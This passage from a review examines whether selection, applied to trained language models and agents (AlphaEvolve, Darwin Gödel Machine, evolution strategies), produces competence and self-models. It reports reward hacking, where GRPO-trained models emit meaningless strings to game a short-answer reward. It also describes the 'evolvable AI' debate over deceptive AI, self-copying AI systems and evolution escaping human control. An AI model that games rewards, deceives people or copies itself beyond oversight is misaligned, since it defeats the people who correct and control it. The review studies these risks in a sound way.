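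Two 2026 papers on a simulation called Genesis try to distinguish between these explanations. Its agents have no fitness function and survive only if they meet the constraints of their world. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026) reports that evolution stayed active under these conditions but reached a ceiling. The researchers then let agents change their surroundings by releasing chemicals, which should have helped if the environment was too poor, but the ceiling remained. The agents' structure began to grow only when the researchers introduced an indirect encoding and protected new species from immediate competition with established ones.

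This favours the encoding explanation only slightly. The other paper, *Genesis* (2026), bases the result on two early runs of 500 generations and says this is not yet enough to establish the hypothesis. Releasing chemicals is only one way to enrich an environment. Because the researchers introduced the encoding and the protection together, either could have caused the growth. A cleaner test would protect new species in every run and change only the encoding.

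## What selection has produced starting from trained models

Random mutation is an inefficient way to improve a program because most random edits break it. A language model trained on human-written code can propose edits that usually make sense, so far fewer useless variants have to be tested. Developers also apply selection to language models themselves, either by changing their parameters at random and favouring the changes that help or by reinforcement learning. The resulting agents can do far more than anything artificial selection has produced from scratch. But they start from what people have written, so their fast development is evidence about selection only where selection, rather than the starting model, produced the improvement.

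### Evolving programs with a language model

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system of the same name that evolves programs. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent program from an archive, along with some other earlier programs as inspiration, and put them in a prompt with their scores.
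2. Ask a language model for an edit. The model specifies which lines of the parent to remove and writes new ones.
3. Apply the edit, run the new program and score it. Easy tests come first, so that bad programs fail before they use much computation.
4. Store promising programs in the archive with their scores, and start again.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this loop as one that "mimics natural selection". The language model supplies the variation, programs inherit most of their parent's code, and the evaluation function is the fitness function. But the model sees how earlier programs scored before it proposes a change, so the variation is not blind.

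The archive keeps different kinds of program as well as the highest scorers. If it kept only the best program, the search could get stuck at a local optimum.

One of the tasks was to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that uses gradient descent to search for shorter methods. Each new version's score depended on the fewest multiplications it achieved and on how many of its runs achieved that number, so a version could score better without setting a record. After 15 edits, the evolved program found a method that takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years. (Some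 known methods take fewer than 49, but they can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices.)

AlphaEvolve improved the best known result for 14 sizes of matrix multiplication. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it also matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent, often by a small margin. For example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, where the previous record was 592.

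Google also uses some of the evolved programs. One assigns jobs to machines in its data centres and recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. Another sped up an important calculation in the training of Gemini, Google's language model, by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve thus slightly shortened the training of the model that proposes its edits. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to customers in July 2026, according to Nawalgaria, one of the company's product managers.

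### What evolution added to the language model

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to find out which mattered. In one version, the language model always received the original program instead of improved ones from the archive. This version did worse on both matrix multiplication and the sphere problem, so selection improved the results beyond what repeated requests to the same model could achieve. Matrix multiplication results also got worse when a single small language model replaced the usual mixture of a small and a large one.

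Both selection and the language model therefore helped, but these tests don't measure how much each contributed. None of them replaced the language model with random edits, which would have shown how far selection gets without human knowledge. A comparison with FunSearch, an older system, gives some idea of how much the language model matters. FunSearch used millions of proposals from small models to evolve functions of up to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands to evolve programs of up to hundreds of lines. Better language models probably explain part of that reduction, but AlphaEvolve also gives its models more information about the problem and about earlier attempts.

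The design of the search also affects the results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. It also outperformed two other open-source systems on six of nine problems under matched conditions.

People did much of the remaining work. The mathematicians Javier Gómez Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries and advised on how to present them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions. The automated search may take days, but the development time should include the months people spent designing the fitness function.

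AlphaEvolve also needs a fitness function that a computer can calculate. Novikov and colleagues say this rules out tasks that require manual experiments. This requirement also makes it hard to select for skill at handling unfamiliar situations.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve evolves solutions to problems, not agents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) applies a similar method to a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the ordinary program that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. Clune, who proposed AI-generating algorithms, was a senior researcher on the project.

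The process begins with a single agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system chooses a parent from its archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring, though every agent has some chance of being chosen. The parent examines records of its attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the resulting agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.

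The language model stays fixed during this process, and only the program around it evolves. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the original agent solved 20 per cent of the tasks and the best evolved agent solved 50 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best agents had gained more precise editing tools and could attempt a task several times and choose the best result.

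Zhang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions:

- When the original agent made all the changes, so that improved agents could not use their new abilities to modify code, scores rose at first but soon levelled off.
- When the system kept only the latest working agent, a bad change made later improvement harder.

Both did worse than the full system. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, much as one Avida population lost a useful function just before it evolved EQU.

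To test whether the evolved code suited only one language model, Zhang and colleagues combined it with others. The scores on SWE-bench were:

| Language model | With the original code | With the evolved code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used during evolution | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

Replacing Claude 3.5 with Claude 3.7 lowered the score by 1 point with the original code but raised it by 9.5 points with the evolved code. The evolved code scored 40.5 points higher than the original with Claude 3.7, but only 10 points higher with o3-mini. How much selection contributed to the result therefore depends on which model uses the evolved code.

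The improvements also carried over to other tasks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, so it is unlikely that selection had only found tricks for one benchmark. But selection only changed how the agent uses a model that could already program. The model also generated every proposed change, and eighty rounds of random edits would almost certainly have achieved nothing.

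The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and still fell short of the best proprietary agents of the time. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have caught up. They think a future version could rewrite the code that trains its language model, which would remove the most obvious limit on its improvement. Each trial would then take far more computation, which is the problem Byrnes raised about searching for learning algorithms.

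### Later self-improving agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine selects parents mainly by their own scores, but the agent with the best score may not have the best descendants. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent on its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. For example, it would rank an agent that solves 30 per cent of its tasks but has descendants that solve 45 per cent above one that solves 40 per cent and has descendants that do no better.

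Another system in the survey, Live-SWE-agent, modifies its own tools while working on a problem instead of between generations. This shortens the time between a variation and its effect, though the process is more like one animal learning than a population evolving.

Hyperagents, which followed in 2026, lets the system edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that this approach has produced gains in several domains, and calls such systems "fully open-ended". That description seems premature. Hughes and colleagues define an open-ended system as one that keeps producing things that are both new and learnable, and being able to edit every part of its program doesn't guarantee that a system will do this.

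### Random changes to a model's parameters

Selection can also act on the language model itself. Evolution strategies are methods that create many slightly different copies of a network, score them and combine the changes in proportion to the scores. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used one to change all the parameters of models with up to 8 billion of them. The update is

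θ_new = θ_old + α × (1/N) × Σ Z_n ε_n

θ stands for the parameters, N is the number of copies, and ε_n is the random change that copy n received. Z_n is how far that copy's score was above or below the average, measured in standard deviations, and α sets the size of the step.

Suppose there are two copies and one parameter. The first copy's change is +1 and the second's is −1, and the first scores better. Then Z is 1 for the first copy and −1 for the second, so the average of Z × ε is 1 and the parameter increases by α. The worse copy contributes as much to this increase as the better one, because it shows which direction to avoid. Neither copy is kept, so this imitates evolution less literally than AlphaEvolve's archive does.

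Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. From 100, 50, 6 and 3, for instance, one can reach 950 by calculating 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared it with two widely used forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. The answers are the variants, so this is selection in the broad sense. The percentages of puzzles solved were:

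| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
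| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy did best on every model, even though the researchers tuned the settings of PPO and GRPO for each one and kept the evolution settings the same. The smallest Qwen model solved so few puzzles at first that reinforcement learning had almost no successes to strengthen. Random changes to the parameters may have produced a model that succeeded more often, which selection could then favour. The result still depended heavily on the starting model, as evolution brought the smallest Qwen model to 14.4 per cent and the largest to 66.8 per cent.

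In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for giving short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless a penalty kept them close to their original behaviour. Models trained with the evolution strategy did not, even without a penalty. The researchers suggest that selecting on the average result of many slightly different copies makes it harder to exploit a flaw in the reward. That is plausible, but they tested it on only one model and one simple reward.

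### Why a population of 30 was enough

Qiu and colleagues used surprisingly few copies per round, only 30. Earlier evolution strategies often used 10,000 or more for networks with a few million parameters or fewer. Qiu and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have low intrinsic dimensionality, meaning that a small number of combined changes to the parameters is enough to adapt them to a new task. If so, most of the needed capability comes from pretraining, and selection only has to find a good direction among relatively few.

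*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from the opposite case, in which selection starts with an untrained network. It introduces EGGROLL, a method that greatly reduces the computation needed for large populations. Normally, each copy of the network needs its own random number for every parameter, which means nearly 17 million numbers for a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters. EGGROLL can generate the whole change to that table by multiplying a column of 4,096 random numbers by a row of 4,096, so it needs only 8,192. This allows a single chip to test many copies at once.

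Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to pretrain a small language model from scratch, with populations from 2 to 1,048,576. A population of 2 did much worse than larger ones. The largest population reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, slightly lower than the 3.58 bits of a comparable network trained by gradient descent on batches of the same size. But that run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). The two networks also had different designs, so the difference in error can't be attributed to the training method alone.

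Selection can therefore pretrain a language model, at least a very small one, but this takes a great deal of compute. The model also learned from human text, just as models trained by gradient descent do. This experiment shows that inherited human data and gradients are separate advantages, since evolutionary search can use the data without using gradients.

On models that were already trained, EGGROLL did about as well as reinforcement learning or better. An RWKV model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 35 per cent of Countdown puzzles after training with EGGROLL, compared with 23 per cent after the same time on the same chip with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. RWKV's design leaves more memory free for testing variants. On Qwen models, EGGROLL and GRPO performed similarly, so the large advantage that Qiu and colleagues found may not hold generally. An RWKV model with 14 billion parameters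 improved from 7 to 33 per cent on one set of competition mathematics problems after 12 hours on 32 chips. On a harder set, it improved only from 11 to 13 per cent.

Later work has made the method even more efficient. EGGROLL normally tests every random change twice, once added to the parameters and once subtracted. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) tests each change only once. In 14 experiments on trained models, with both versions given equal time, the single-test version did significantly better in 11 and never significantly worse.

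Sarkar and colleagues also proved that, in very large networks, an evolution strategy's average update approaches that of gradient descent if the random changes are small enough. This agrees with Whitelam and colleagues' earlier result about small mutations. The success of evolution strategies on language models therefore mainly shows that selection can approximate a gradient with little computation when the starting model is good. It is not much evidence that populations can find things gradient methods can't.

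### How fast trained agents have improved

Most developers who apply selection to a trained language model use reinforcement learning. The research organisation METR measures how quickly the agents built on such models have improved. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gave a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had tested in March 2026.

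This is at least a 270-fold increase in three years, or a doubling about every four and a half months. It is relevant to sophisticated agents because long tasks usually require a system to keep to a goal over many steps and recover from mistakes. Nothing comparable has happened in the simulated worlds where selection starts from scratch.

The most recent figure is the least certain, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. They don't show how far beyond 16 hours the model's horizon extends. In March 2026 METR also corrected its statistical model, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR had estimated in January, before the correction, that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, so the true doubling time may be slightly longer.

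A model with a horizon of 16 hours fails half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, so its horizon doesn't imply that it can reliably do two days of anybody's work. A task that takes a person a long time is also not necessarily difficult for a model.

Time horizons also do not show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because METR tests finished systems, which differ in size, pretraining and the programs that let them use tools. Epoch AI reports that the computation used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, which would be a 125-fold increase over the same three years. To isolate the effect of selection, developers would have to measure one model's horizon before and after reinforcement learning, using the same tools both times.

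### The dispute over evolvable AI

In all these systems, people decide what counts as success and control which variants continue. *Evolvable AI*, by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry (PNAS, April 2026), argues that AI systems might start to evolve outside human control. The argument depends on a distinction between two settings, which Rana and Singh (2026) summarise in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. In a breeder setting, people control which AI systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. In an ecosystem setting, the systems copy themselves and compete in an open environment, and those that spread best become more common whether or not anybody wants them.

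Müller, Steels and Szathmáry treat several ways of modifying a language model as its genetic material, including further training, add-on sets of parameters and merging two models. This kind of inheritance could make digital evolution much faster than biological evolution. A copied AI system keeps everything the original learned, which avoids the loss that Pope blamed for evolution's slowness, and a merged system can combine what two systems learned separately. Copying a system also takes far less time than raising an animal.

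The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat. But in his commentary *Domesticated, not feral*, he argues that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close it is, because today's systems resemble domestic animals, whose reproduction people control. He also thinks deceptive behaviour in AI comes from training, so it is not a sign that Darwinian evolution has begun.

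Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeding can go wrong too. A breeder selects on how a system behaves in tests, and tests can miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, a thousand tests have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the failure. They also argue that deception matters wherever it comes from, because a system that can manipulate people might gain the ability to copy itself with heritable changes.

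In some experiments, AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. These experiments have been cited in discussing how soon AI systems could evolve, with the acknowledgment that the ability to copy did not itself come from evolution. Copying alone also doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

Müller and colleagues also argue that the possible harm is too great to wait for certainty. They want regulators to act now because self-accelerating feedback and secrecy in AI development make the timing hard to predict. This may be a good reason for precautions, but it is not evidence that an ecosystem of evolving AI is near, so Boudry's objection still holds on that point. They themselves say that evolvable AI may be only in its earliest stages.

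Rana and Singh propose making the disagreement easier to test by checking an AI system and its surroundings for five properties: the ability to create new copies or instances, changes that persist from one version to the next, ways of producing variation, pressures that favour some variants, and access to an outside environment. The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has inheritance, variation and selection, but it belongs in the breeder setting because the researchers' program chooses the parents and the agents run in isolated environments with strict time limits. Evidence for the ecosystem setting would be a lineage of agents in which a heritable change arose, helped its carriers make more copies, and became more common without anyone choosing it.

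## Whether selection for competence favours a model of oneself

Nobody selected any of the agents described so far for having a self-model. They survived or scored well by finding food, solving puzzles or fixing software. If such agents acquire self-models anyway, it is probably because the models help them perform. Some mathematical results connect competence with having a model of the agent's surroundings, but extending them to a model of the agent itself takes further argument.

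### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is about regulators, which act to keep outcomes steady despite disturbances. It gives examples such as an airport's control tower and the part of a cow's brain that controls its blood temperature.

The outcome depends on both the state of the system and what the regulator does. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more varied. They prove that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy follows a fixed rule h, which assigns one action to each state:

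h: S → R

S is the set of the system's states and R is the set of the regulator's actions. Suppose that when a room is cold, a heating system sometimes turns on the boiler and sometimes does nothing, and that these actions lead to different temperatures. The heating system could make the temperature less varied by always choosing the action that leads to the more common temperature overall, so the temperature's entropy was not the lowest possible. If both actions lead to the same temperature, the simplest regulator uses only one of them. The simplest regulator that minimises entropy therefore takes only one action in each state.

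Conant and Ashby call this rule a model because the regulator's actions then mirror the system's states. They infer that a brain must learn by modelling its environment to regulate survival successfully and efficiently.

This is a very weak notion of a model. It includes a regulator that does the same thing in every state, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* adds that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it doesn't have to infer it. Outcomes can also have low entropy without being good, as when a faulty thermostat keeps a room permanently freezing. Conant and Ashby themselves allow that a more complicated regulator could do equally well without being a model. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, concludes that theorems of this kind provide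 no evidence that agents need internal models, because their definition of a model covers even systems that don't use one.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* proposes conditions under which a regulator would need a real model. The regulator must act optimally, receive information in two stages, and have reason to store as little as possible between them. The second stage must also be able to set it many different tasks, so that any difference in what it should believe about the system matters for at least one of them. What it stores must then be equivalent to the probabilities it should give to the system's possible states. For example, a courier who hears the traffic news at breakfast and learns the delivery address at noon should remember which roads are closed but can forget the rest of the news. By the same reasoning, the courier should remember how much petrol is in the van if some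 of the possible addresses are far away.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. These beliefs may be trivial. For example, an observer can credit a doorstop with an unchanging belief that the door is open.

Their result also covers regulators that control themselves, as an animal does when it keeps its body warm. Even then, the model in the theorem is of the environment rather than of the regulator itself. An animal that shivers whenever its skin gets cold may need no other information about its body.

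### What a general agent must know about its environment

Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proved a much stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. They make four main assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the environment's whole state and doesn't choose its actions at random.
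- The agent accepts goals of up to n steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal can also offer a choice between several such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the probability that a given action in one state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

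|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent achieves at least 80 per cent of the best possible success rate. The estimate is then off by at most 0.11 if the agent can do this for goals of up to 51 steps, and by at most 0.06 if it can do so for goals of up to 201 steps.

The method is to offer the agent two incompatible goals and see which it pursues. Suppose a robot that tries to climb a kerb succeeds 70 per cent of the time. We ask it to try ten times and to have either at most r successes or more than r, and its first action must show which goal it has chosen. The chance of at most six successes is 35 per cent, and the chance of at most seven is 62 per cent. A perfect agent therefore aims for more than r successes when r is 6 and for at most r when r is 7. We can infer from this switch, without inspecting the robot's internals, that its success rate is about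 0.7.

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the average error shrank as the agent learned to achieve longer goals, even though the agent broke the fourth assumption by failing completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and don't see the whole state, provided δ is below one half. But the goals must refer to the environment's true state, because an agent can perfectly achieve goals that refer only to its observations without knowing the world behind those observations.

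The theorem applies to any sufficiently competent agent, whether it evolved or learned by gradient descent, but it doesn't show that selection will produce such an agent. It shows that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be perfect at goals concerning only the next state without containing a model, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work.

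### When the model has to include the agent

The proof treats the agent as separate from its environment, so it applies to the agent's body only if the description of the environment includes that body. Suppose a delivery robot's battery level is part of the state, and its goals include long trips. The robot's choices must then reflect how much each action drains the battery, which amounts to a model of part of its body.

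If the body never changes, its effects are part of the probabilities. A robot with a short arm has to choose as if it knew that reaching for the top shelf fails, but the theorem doesn't require it to store the length of its arm separately from the height of the shelf.

In this set-up, the environment doesn't include the agent's knowledge, its internal states or its way of choosing actions. The theorem therefore can't show that a general agent must model them, and any argument that the agent should has to start from how such a model would benefit it.

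### What it is worth to know what one knows

Suppose an agent gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 2 for a wrong one, and gains 0.7 if it looks the answer up. On half the questions, it is certain of the answer and right. On the rest, it is right only 20 per cent of the time, so answering them gives it an average of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.4 points per question.

| What the agent does | Questions it is certain about | Other questions | Average |
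|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 1 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| Always looks the answer up | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Answers only when certain | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 |

Selection on the score alone would favour the third agent, even though nobody rewarded self-knowledge. Answering scores higher on average than looking up when the agent's chance p of being right satisfies p − 2(1 − p) > 0.7, or p > 0.9.

The advantage over always looking up is only 0.15 per question, and errors in self-knowledge can more than cancel it. An agent that misjudges one in five questions of each kind averages 0.61 and would do better to look everything up. It has to judge at least seven questions in eight correctly to break even. Selection can still get started, because an agent can begin cautiously. One that recognises only half of the questions it is certain about, and looks up everything else, averages 0.775. Selection could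 then improve its self-knowledge in small steps.

The scoring matters just as much. If wrong answers aren't penalised and the agent can't look anything up, guessing always scores at least as well as staying silent, so selection doesn't favour agents that can tell what they know from what they are guessing.

A high score also doesn't prove that the agent has a self-model. If all the hard questions are about chemistry, the agent could score well by following a fixed rule of looking up chemistry questions. If it then learned chemistry, it would still look them up under that rule, whereas an agent that tracks its own knowledge would start answering them directly.

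### When a fixed rule is cheaper

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. As Richens and colleagues describe his view, intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to the world without storing a representation of it. Their theorem counts against this view for agents with many long-term goals, but a reactive agent may still do well without a model of itself. The simulated agents that walked inland for food needed only to react to their current water level.

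Fixed rules become less reliable when the body changes. Conant and Ashby note that if a regulated system's behaviour slowly changes, the best regulator has to change with it. A robot that has lost part of a leg needs a new way of walking, and it can work one out sooner if it stores information about its legs and can correct it.

Whether selection favours a body model depends on how often bodies change. Suppose an injury halves the number of offspring an animal has, and a body model prevents this loss but reduces every animal's offspring by 1 per cent. Selection then favours the model only if more than 2 per cent of animals suffer the injury. Engineers can lower this threshold by not penalising agents for the computation they use. They can also damage agents often enough during selection to exceed it.

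A little experimental evidence suggests that usefulness matters. In *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026) trained a network with fewer than 100,000 parameters to predict a signal that its own actions affected. Extra training taught it to represent whether it was currently acting. After that training ended, Ye could still read this information from the network with 94.9 per cent accuracy. In a comparison network, whose actions came from random noise instead of its own state, accuracy fell from 91.9 to 53.9 per cent, close to chance. Ye concludes that such a representation lasts only if it helps the network predict.

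But the representation arose because the extra training rewarded it directly, not because it was useful. In a related test, even such training did not make the network reliably store whether it had acted recently, and Ye's probe detected only 12.3 per cent of the moments when it had. Yet Ye reports that the network could fully allow for its own actions when predicting. If this holds beyond one tiny network, selection for competence may often produce agents that take account of themselves without representing themselves in a form they can use for anything else.

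### Other agents who predict you

Other agents provide a different reason to have a self-model. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that to predict someone who is predicting you, you have to consider what they expect you to do. The paper describes idealised agents that predict their own actions along with everything else they will observe.

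In one of their cases, two copies of an AI agent must each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Say each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. An agent that treats its partner's choice as independent of its own will defect, because defecting gets it a higher score whatever the partner does, and both copies score 1. An agent that models itself and recognises its partner as a copy expects both to make the same choice, so it cooperates and scores 3.

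This reasoning relies on evidential decision theory, which counts an agent's choice as evidence of what similar agents will do. On the more orthodox view, only the effects of the choice matter. Selection can favour cooperation whichever view is right, because cooperators score higher where copies mostly meet copies, whatever their reasons for cooperating. But a simple rule of cooperating with any agent that carries the right label would score just as well until other agents learned to fake the label.

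An agent doesn't always need a self-model to stop rivals from predicting it. A footballer whose penalties have become predictable can kick left or right at random, which takes no knowledge of past habits. A self-model is more useful when agents share some interests and need others to form accurate expectations of them, as in a negotiation.

### Two accounts of how self-models evolved

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey traces self-models to social prediction. An animal with some access to its own hunger, fear and anger can use them to guess what others will do in a similar situation. Meulemans and colleagues make a similar argument about artificial agents, and cite the neuroscientist Michael Graziano on the importance of such predictions in human social life. The method works only if the others are similar enough, so a person's feelings are a better guide to another person's behaviour than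 to an octopus's.

Richens and colleagues doubt that evolution needed social pressures to produce advanced cognitive abilities, because simple navigation goals already require a world model that could support those abilities. This is a reasonable objection to social theories of intelligence in general. It is weaker against Humphrey's account of self-models, since their theorem doesn't require an agent to model its own hunger or anger. Evidence that solitary animals track their own internal states as well as social animals do would challenge his account more directly.

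A brain can't process everything at once, so it has to select which signals to concentrate on. Graziano proposes that it controls this process with a simplified model of its own attention, much as it controls an arm with a model of the arm. This is close to the good regulator theorem, with attention as the system being regulated, and it has the same weakness, because a fixed rule such as "turn towards loud noises" can also control attention without a model. A model becomes worth having when the agent has to anticipate where its attention will go, for example to avoid distraction during a long task.

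Both accounts describe benefits that a self-model could have brought our ancestors. They don't show that self-models evolved because of these benefits, or that selection would also produce self-models in machines.

### Which grades of self-model the arguments reach

The case is strongest for a model of one's body. Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that a competent agent must have one if its body's condition changes, counts as part of the environment's state, and affects many multi-step goals. Simulated agents often have a fixed body and a narrow set of tasks, so they may well lack such a model.

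There is no comparable theorem for a model of one's own abilities and knowledge, but the question-answering example shows that ordinary rewards can favour one. For this to happen, mistakes must be penalised, the agent must have an alternative to acting on its own judgement, and no simple feature of the task can indicate which cases are hard. Developers can arrange these conditions, and many real jobs already meet them.

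The same example partly supports the view that selection favours a model of current internal states, because an agent that judges each question separately has to track how uncertain it is now. On Graziano's account, the agent would also model its own attention. Neither the example nor Graziano's account explains why selection would give an agent access to its other internal states, such as which of two goals is guiding its behaviour, unless other agents or later tasks make that information useful.

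The arguments give little support to the idea that selection favours a model of oneself as lasting through time. An agent that has to predict its future actions, or protect a reputation, would benefit from treating its past and future as those of a single agent. But an agent can complete a long task by following notes it wrote earlier without representing itself as their author. Selection would favour this model only if agents often faced choices in which it mattered that the same agent would live with the result.

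## What self-models have been found in machines

Robots have had usable models of their own bodies for about twenty years, because engineers built them in. The evidence for the other grades of self-model comes mainly from language models and is much harder to interpret. A language model may have copied what it seems to know about itself from human text, or its developers may have trained it directly to report on itself. A self-model is good evidence about the effects of selecting for competence only if it arose while training rewarded something else.

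### Robots that work out their own shape

In 2006 the roboticists Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot whose software started with no information about how its parts fitted together. It had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured how far its body tilted. It worked out its shape in rounds:

1. The robot makes a movement, at first a random one, and records how its body tilts.
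2. A program improves 15 candidate models of the body by trial and error until they fit the recorded data.
3. The program looks for the movement whose result the candidates disagree about most, and the robot performs it next.

After 16 rounds, the program used the best model to design a gait in simulation, and the robot walked. When the lower part of one leg came off, the program inferred that the leg had become shorter and designed a new gait. Robots that recover from damage by physical trial and error alone need hundreds or thousands of tests, while this one needed 16 movements and about 250,000 simulations.

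The program found the robot's shape by selection in the broad sense, trying many candidate bodies and keeping those that fitted the data. But the designers chose to give the robot a self-model, and they chose its form and how the robot would use it. After the damage, they let the program change only the sizes of the limbs. So the robot shows how useful a body model can be, but not that selection for walking would have produced one.

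Lipson's group later replaced the hand-written simulation with neural networks. In 2019 a robot arm learned to predict its own movements from about a thousand random ones. In 2022 another arm learned which parts of space it occupied by watching itself through five cameras, and a 2025 successor needed only short videos from one camera. In each case the engineers trained the network specifically to model the body.

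### Predicting and describing one's own behaviour

Language models sometimes seem able to predict their own behaviour. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) tested this by training one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first's. The first model predicted itself more accurately, although the second had been trained on examples of the first model's behaviour.

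This result is weaker evidence of a self-model than it seems. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that the model could be simulating its own processing. If someone asks whether its reply to a question would mention dogs, it can start working out the reply and check for dogs. A pocket calculator could "predict" its own answers in the same way. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) adds that two models with different training may differ in ways that make one better at predicting itself, without any introspection. Developers had also trained the model to predict itself, so the result doesn't show that this ability arises from training for other things.

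*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested models without such training. The tasks included predicting a particular word in an upcoming reply and identifying which of several similar questions had led to a reply. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

In another task, models had to predict immediately which side of an ethical dilemma they would choose after thinking it through. GPT 5.2's predictions were closer to its eventual choices than the answers it gave when asked to choose at once. The model may have some knowledge of its own future decisions, or the request for a prediction may just have made it consider the dilemma more broadly. Naphade and colleagues found some support for the second explanation in another model, whose attention was spread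 over more of the text when it had to predict its own choice.

They also found that such knowledge can arise as a by-product. They trained a small model to begin its replies to 500 questions with randomly chosen words. Afterwards, the model could often answer "What will my first word likely be?", although that question was not in its training.

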